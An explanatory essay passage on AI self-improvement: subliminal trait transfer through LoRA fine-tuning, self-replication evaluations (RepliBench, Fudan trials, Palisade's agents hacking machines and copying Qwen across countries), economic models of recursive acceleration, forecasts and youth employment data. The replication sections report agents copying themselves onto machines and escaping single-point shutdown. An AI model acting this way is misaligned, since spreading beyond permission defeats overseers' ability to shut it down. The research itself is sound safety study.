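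Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each table of weights. A number called the rank sets the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the table itself. With so few numbers to adjust, the student may reproduce the teacher's lists through a shortcut that also changes which animals it names as favorites.

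The effect also depended on the system prompt, the opening instruction that tells a model what it is. During training, Qwen's default prompt told the student that it was Qwen. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves:

| LoRA rank | Same system prompt as in training | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
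| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect peaked in the middle and disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also varied with the trait and the model. The dolphin trait never transferred, and Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. But when both training and testing used a prompt identifying the model as ChatGPT, the share for wolves reached 97.9%.

These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but they don't show whether it is only an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test their explanation there. A preference for wolves is also a simple trait, and a complicated habit might not pass through lists of numbers as easily.

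A successor trained from scratch should be much less exposed to this effect because it doesn't share a base model with its predecessor. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes several models from one base and uses one of them to write training data for the others. Reading the data wouldn't reveal the problem, and a careless test could miss it too. An evaluator who left out the system prompt would have found that a student mentioned wolves 12.9% of the time, when in normal use it mentioned them half the time.

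### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations of skills such as buying cloud computing time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

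The rise is large, but the tasks were simplified and run in controlled settings, and AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later stages. A real attempt would also have to get through every stage unnoticed. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without instructions. It had seen no evidence of a model trying spontaneously.

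Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already made a much stronger claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They put two openly available models in a scaffold and told them to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate working copy with the same functions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five.

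This shows that models of that time could carry out a long technical job, but the "red line" in the title suggests more than the experiment tested. The system already had its own weights and scaffold in a folder, and a machine powerful enough for two copies, so it didn't have to obtain weights or computing power. It also had no defences to overcome. With only ten trials, Llama's true success rate could easily lie anywhere between about 20% and 80%. In another scenario, a system copied itself before shutting down, but only because the researchers had added code that told it to. In one failed trial, the system shut down the server that was running its own model.

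*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up by the Fudan group, defends the approach by arguing that earlier evaluations covered only separate subtasks, while this one covered the whole process. That is a fair point, but the process tested here was easier than the one AISI has in mind.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) raises the different objection that such tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted. Its own test gives agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, without mentioning replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar design and counts a replication only if the new copy works. A human operator would also start more copies of an overloaded service, so an agent that does so in these tests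 may just be doing its job. An agent that copied itself to machines it had no permission to use would be more worrying.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies AI risks, reported tests in which agents had to break into another computer and set up a copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. GPT-5.4 reached 33%, as did Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics chip.

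The 81% isn't strictly a rate of self-copying, because Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights and the researchers had them install a copy of Qwen instead. Qwen did copy itself, and in one run it moved through computers in four countries, taking about 50 minutes for each successful step. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the researchers' main worry is that shutting down one infected computer wouldn't be enough if working copies existed elsewhere.

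Palisade also built a simulator with an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. This implies a doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call the result an upper limit. They had given the test machines weak defences and told the agents which ones to attack.

Security specialists agreed that the result was new but doubted that it would carry over to well-defended networks. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be very conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the weights at about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second.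 The experts it interviewed were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own. These objections are good reasons to expect a much lower success rate outside the laboratory, but they depend partly on the size of the models, and small models are getting better.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how little hardware a model would need to replicate itself, looking at cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The more capable GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests.

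Zhou and Freeman estimate, based on simplified tests, that small models will reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. At three days per doubling, it would take about six weeks to reach the 13,000 copies that Palisade's simulation produced in half a day. People would have more time to respond, but there would be no central point at which to shut the system down.

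### The hardware for copying and for building

Copying a model takes very little computing power compared with training one. Pan and colleagues ran two copies of Qwen2.5-72B on eight A100 graphics chips, or about four per copy. The model's 72 billion weights take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes.

Alibaba trained that model on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every weight and every token:

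6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would need about 2,000 years to finish the run, and the eight chips in the experiment about 250. With 16,000 chips, the number Schaeffer and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, the run would take about six weeks. A large collection of hacked computers would be a poor substitute, because chips in a training run exchange data constantly and ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links inside a datacentre.

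All that computation would only produce another model about as good as Qwen2.5-72B. Building a better one would also require research, and a model small enough to spread through household devices is unlikely to be good at research.

A copy is also much easier to check than a successor. A computer can compare two files of weights bit by bit and show within minutes that they are identical, so a hundredth copy can be as faithful as the first. This comparison doesn't work for a successor, because its weights are supposed to be different. Its makers have to test what it can do and how it behaves, and a fault like the preference for wolves may appear only under a prompt they didn't think to try.

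## 2017–2026: whether AI research would speed itself up

Good's intelligence explosion happens only if AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder to find. Since 2017, economists have used existing models of how research effort produces new ideas to work out when AI progress would speed itself up.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones began this work in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated research as a set of tasks that machines could gradually take over, and derived conditions under which an economy's growth would accelerate or even become explosive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. It also cites the main evidence against such acceleration, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which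 found that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has taken ever more research effort.

### The growth condition

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability. Let R be research effort. A standard model, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and below 1 some of the effort goes into duplicated work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

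growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

If research effort (R) stays the same, growth in software efficiency (A) slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of R allows λ/β doublings of A. This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

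growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β) = constant × A^(β(r−1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 0.5. At r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 7% (a factor of 2^0.1) with every doubling, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The table also includes a case in which a fixed number of people do the research without AI.

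| Who does the research | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI, r = 1.2 | 6 months | 90 months |
| AI, r = 1 | 12 months | 120 months |
| AI, r = 0.8 | 22 months | 167 months |
| A fixed number of people | 272 months | 898 months |

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to only 179 months however many doublings there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency within 15 years. That can't happen, because at some point no further savings are possible. At r = 0.8, the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration needed for an explosion, but ten doublings still take less than a fifth as long as they do with the fixed staff.

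The cases also look similar for years. The first five doublings take 52 months at r = 1.2, 60 at r = 1 and 69 at r = 0.8. With noisy measurements, an observer could easily spend most of that time unsure which case applied.

### Estimates of r

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, near the boundary.

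In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce very fast progress without any additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add that the outcome depends not only on r but also on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how far software is from the limits of efficiency. Both papers rely heavily on the same earlier estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

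The initial speed-up can matter more than r. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Davidson considers a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year possible. If that means a thousandfold gain in efficiency, it is ten doublings. At r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, the first doubling would have to take about 1.6 months for all ten to fit into 12 months. Automation would initially have to make progress more than seven times as fast as in the table, before any acceleration from r. The article also reports estimates from interviews with AI researchers, which range from a twofold to a twentyfold speed-up.

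Running more copies of an AI researcher may also help less than the model assumes, which would mean a low λ and therefore a low r. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of agents solve many problems sooner but add little on the hardest ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test with a similar result. Agents tried to shorten the training of a small language model, a task on which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Both findings concern present agents, and better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

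### Tasks left to people

The growth condition assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, they limit the gain, just as reviewing and testing limit the gain from faster coding. When AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes at most five times as fast. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, then

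speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI did 80% of the work 10 times as fast, the speed-up would be about 3.6. If it did 95% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 20, and at 99% it would be 100, so automating the last few percent adds far more than automating the first 80%. Aghion, Jones and Jones make a similar point about whole economies, where essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth however good machines become at everything else.

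The cap also ends the feedback, because R stops rising once it has grown fivefold, no matter how good the software gets. At r = 1.2 and β = 0.5, λ is 0.6, so a fivefold rise in R makes software progress 5^0.6, or 2.6, times as fast. But ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress returns to its old pace after about three more doublings of A. For acceleration to continue, AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining work. It has done so recently at Anthropic, if the company's own index of automation is roughly right.

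Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and show that they can happen even without people in the loop. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Some parts of the software are also near their limit. A routine that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with the basic design of models, where a real test takes many.

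### Whether research labour can replace chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If automation multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

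How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that the amount of research labour L rises a hundredfold and the computing power for experiments E stays the same, with both starting at 1. Three simple formulas give very different results:

| How labour and computing power combine | Research effort afterwards |
|---|---|
| In fixed proportions: R = the smaller of L and E | 1 |
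| Each partly makes up for the other: R = √(L × E) | 10 |
| Each fully replaces the other: R = (L + E)/2 | about 50 |

People who expect a bottleneck think the first row is close to reality. An idea for a new training method is worth little until somebody trains a model with it, and many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. People who expect labour to help more can answer that better researchers choose better experiments, stop bad ones sooner and learn more from each result.

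Eth and Davidson also have a reply that applies even in the first row. They point out in their summary of the paper that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If that continues, the same chips can run more experiments as A rises, so R can keep rising with A. The same argument applies to the months it takes to train a new model from scratch.

This reply works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same ability level. If they need to test ideas on models close to the best available, each experiment grows as the models do, and the savings disappear. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence for this worry from a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Some algorithmic advances therefore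 seem to help only when combined with more computing power, so a fixed stock of chips would limit the gains from better algorithms.

But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their computing power kept growing. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

The direct evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in relative prices to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. No company has published such an experiment.

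### A product of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues don't need to choose one of these formulas. They measure how strongly each part of the loop responds to the part before it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their condition for progress that accelerates with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips is

r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software efficiency) > 1

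In the simple growth model, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r matters. Here each term can have its own value, and a bottleneck in labour or computing power makes research effort respond less to software efficiency.

They measure ability with Epoch AI's capability index. From the relation between scores and training computation, they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which in their units is an elasticity of 6.5. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one more point makes research 15% more productive, which in time makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point.

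Nobody has measured the increase per point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview, spread over those 16 points, is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

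At 9%, the product is about 0.56, so each point gained from another source eventually leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 points. Feedback of this strength is below the threshold but would still more than double the long-run pace of progress.

The figure of 0.56 is very uncertain in both directions. The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and it applies to people's work, which is only one part of research. By one estimate, salaries for researchers make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. On the other hand, estimates of how fast software improves run from about threefold a year to tenfold. Putting these alternatives into their formula gives the following products:

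| Annual gain in software efficiency | Fourfold gain applies to all research | It applies to a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, and it is hard to reconcile with the index. If each 2.7-fold gain adds 6.5 points, a tenfold annual improvement in software would add 15 points a year. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add another nine or ten, for a total of about 25. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year. A threefold annual improvement in software would give a total of 16 to 18, which is much closer. This rough check suggests that the loop was below the threshold over the period Cunningham and colleagues studied.

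That may have changed recently. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average that starts in early 2025 gives little weight to such a recent change.

### Narrow and broad capability

AI could get much better at some work and hardly better at the rest, which a single score for ability would not show. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide ability into narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which most of the economy needs. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so this feedback loop could accelerate while broad capability, and with it economic growth, did not.

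They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. An AI system might then solve old mathematical problems while remaining mediocre at running a construction project.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the gap might last because an AI system can't get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and for many kinds of work the only source is slow, expensive use in the real world. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the hope that automated researchers might invent a learning method as efficient as a person's, so that AI could pick up new fields from a small amount of real data. Narrow capability would then quickly turn into broad capability. But this argument assumes a conceptual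 advance of the kind that present agents have shown the least ability to make.

### The delay between generations

A better algorithm doesn't help with research until a new model has been trained, tested and put to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model much like that of Cunningham and colleagues. His measure of the loop is a reproduction number, the strength with which an improvement leads to further improvements:

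reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives review, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. A backlog of good ideas awaiting review lowers χ, so a laboratory could strengthen the loop by improving its review process while keeping people involved in that process.

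The delay doesn't affect whether the number exceeds 1. It limits how fast the amplification can go. With a delay of τ, the extra progress can grow at a rate of at most

ln(reproduction number) / τ

If each six-month cycle can multiply an initial advantage by at most 1.5, the advantage can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year. More chips and staff can bring a laboratory closer to that yearly limit, but only a shorter cycle can raise it. Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to draw the same distinction between the strength and the length of a cycle.

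Burtsev ran the model with a half-year delay and different values of a. He chose arbitrary levels of ability to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, and set the pace of progress so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 24 years, in line with surveys of experts. The model also puts a ceiling on ability, so progress gets harder as ability nears it.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
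|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

No one has measured a, χ or σ, so these are not forecasts. Feedback modestly changes the date of AGI but greatly changes the gap between AGI and superintelligence, so people who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive can disagree completely about how soon superintelligence will follow. At a = 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. At a = 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at just under 1.06 and falls below 1 again before AGI.

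Several laboratories can also form a loop together. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.4 of an improvement at the other. The pair's reproduction number is then 1.1, so progress amplifies even though neither laboratory could sustain it alone. The spread of improvements can therefore make the whole field accelerate, even if it also makes it hard for one project to pull far ahead, as Hanson thought it would.

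### Observed progress and Naam's objection

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has since been fairly steady at around 15 points a year, and the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AI doing AI research can't explain much of the 2024 speedup, because coding agents weren't yet doing a substantial part of the work.

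A steady pace of progress doesn't show how strong the feedback is. Staff numbers at leading companies and the world's stock of AI chips have been doubling or tripling each year, which could have sustained progress without any feedback. Feedback might also have grown just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. More generally, Burtsev points out that the slope of a benchmark can't show whether progress is amplifying itself.

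In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected AI to automate its own development eventually, but thought diminishing returns would remain even then. His evidence included that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete only short tasks and that no acceleration was visible. He also said better data could change his conclusion.

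METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

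The public index had not shown this, partly because the newest models weren't public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models trained between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of 1.7, which excluded the newest models.

METR's figures allow a rough check on Naam's. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without it would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Feedback in a steady loop multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − product), so the product is about 0.4. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a product of 0.1 to 0.2 and would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%. Naam therefore probably underestimated the feedback at Anthropic, though he may still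 be right that it can't sustain itself. The same calculation gives a product near 0.2, within Naam's range, for METR's low figure of 1.3, and near 0.5 for its high figure of 3.

The calculation can't rule out a loop above the threshold, because an accelerating process also passes through a doubling on its way up. The data also have serious weaknesses. METR notes that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

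Hyperdimensional reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Both can be true, since a company can also spend on experiments and on running agents. But if the extra progress depended on a surge in that spending, part of it would fade if the spending stopped growing.

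Staff surveys are a poor guide to whether the feedback is strengthening. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. A true doubling of research productivity would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold if the index rose by less than about 4.5 points over the same period.

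METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the study and it wasn't confident. The next few generations of models should be more informative. If the loop is below the threshold and its strength stays the same, Anthropic's pace should level off as long as staff and computing power grow steadily. If the pace keeps rising from one model to the next without faster growth in those inputs, the loop is either still strengthening or has crossed the threshold.

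## 2024–2026: forecasts, jobs and economic planning

It may take several more generations of models to find out whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Governments will set budgets, train workers and approve power stations before then, so economic planners have to work from forecasts, early jobs data and a few scenarios.

### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecast dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought an automated coder was as likely as not to exist by mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland thought the same for mid-2030.

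The definition of an automated coder is easier to meet than it sounds. If a company's engineers produce 100 units of software without AI and 2,000 with it, the company reaches the milestone once AI alone could produce more than 100. Laying off the engineers at that point could still cut output from 2,000 units to just over 100, so an automated coder needn't put programmers out of work.

In November the group forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters all expect it in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

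Other forecasts concern different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told The Decoder in May that he put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. A September paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame. OpenAI has a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher and says it is "making strong progress" towards it, The Indian Express reports.

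In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, and a panel of experts about AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
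| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | None stated | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | AI automates months-long research projects | Trends continue | Possibly by mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

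The institute's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Someone who held both views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their overall median date would be later than 2050.

Part of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from their definitions, since AI might automate research long before it outperforms good lawyers and managers at their whole jobs. But the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Both dates could be right only if automated researchers spent two decades failing to extend AI to other office work.

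AI could match human researchers without speeding up progress much. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, asked how likely progress would be to accelerate more than threefold if AI matched top researchers on a range of research tasks by 2027.

### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, and in November Lifland moved his median for a superhuman researcher from around 2030 to 2027. Forecasts that change this much are a poor basis for a plan that depends on getting the year right.

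A simple version of the group's August model shows why the dates are so sensitive. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the time until coding uplift reaches 20, the level Kokotajlo associates with an automated coder, is

months = d × log₂(19 / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the doubling time, *d*, at five months, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Other defensible inputs give different dates. METR's trials with programmers suggest a lower uplift, and a value of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggests an uplift of 4, which moves it to September 2027. An uplift of 2 with a doubling time of ten months gives early 2030.

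AI Futures Project also extrapolated from time horizons and from company revenue, and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

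Their track record is mixed. In August they judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, though uplift was much further behind. Their model then underestimated the speed-up. Even with its most aggressive settings, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure they infer from METR's study of Anthropic. Another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

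After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues kept their model but looked only at simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date comes from the extreme runs of a model whose predictions had just been far off, so simpler extrapolations are probably a better guide. Extending the recent trend in research taste, or skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's index of automation gives late 2027, and extending the self-reported uplift of Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028.

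METR's study was the biggest reason for the November changes, but its estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other laboratories' models are included. Several well-known people now expect faster progress, but they are largely reacting to the same report about one company.

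The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". That seems to fit the evidence better than treating 2027 as the expected date. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains how to test that forecast and why it will probably turn out wrong.

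### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

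A relative gap in employment can appear without any loss of jobs. If employment in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while employment in the comparison group grew from 100 to 123, the gap would be 19%. It would also be 19% if employment in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 81 and the comparison group didn't change.

The original study also compared workers within the same firm, which rules out explanations that affect all of a firm's hiring, such as a fall in sales. It doesn't rule out causes that affect particular jobs. For example, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies were also ending a hiring boom as interest rates rose.

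Remote work is a rival explanation. Jobs that a language model can help with are mostly done at a computer, so they are the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. It may also find it easier to hire abroad. Either change would reduce openings for young people in occupations that count as exposed to AI.

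If AI is the cause, the gap should appear even in firms whose programmers all work in an office, and should widen as the tools improve. If remote work is the cause, the gap should also appear in jobs that people can do from home but AI does badly. Even a clear link to AI wouldn't prove that AI is already doing juniors' work, since employers may stop hiring them because they expect better tools.

Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the payroll data. Suppose 15 of every 100 young graduates would normally have one of the most exposed jobs. A 19% reduction means about three of them don't get one. If two of those three find other work, unemployment among young graduates rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss. Those two may earn less than they would have, but the unemployment rate doesn't measure that.

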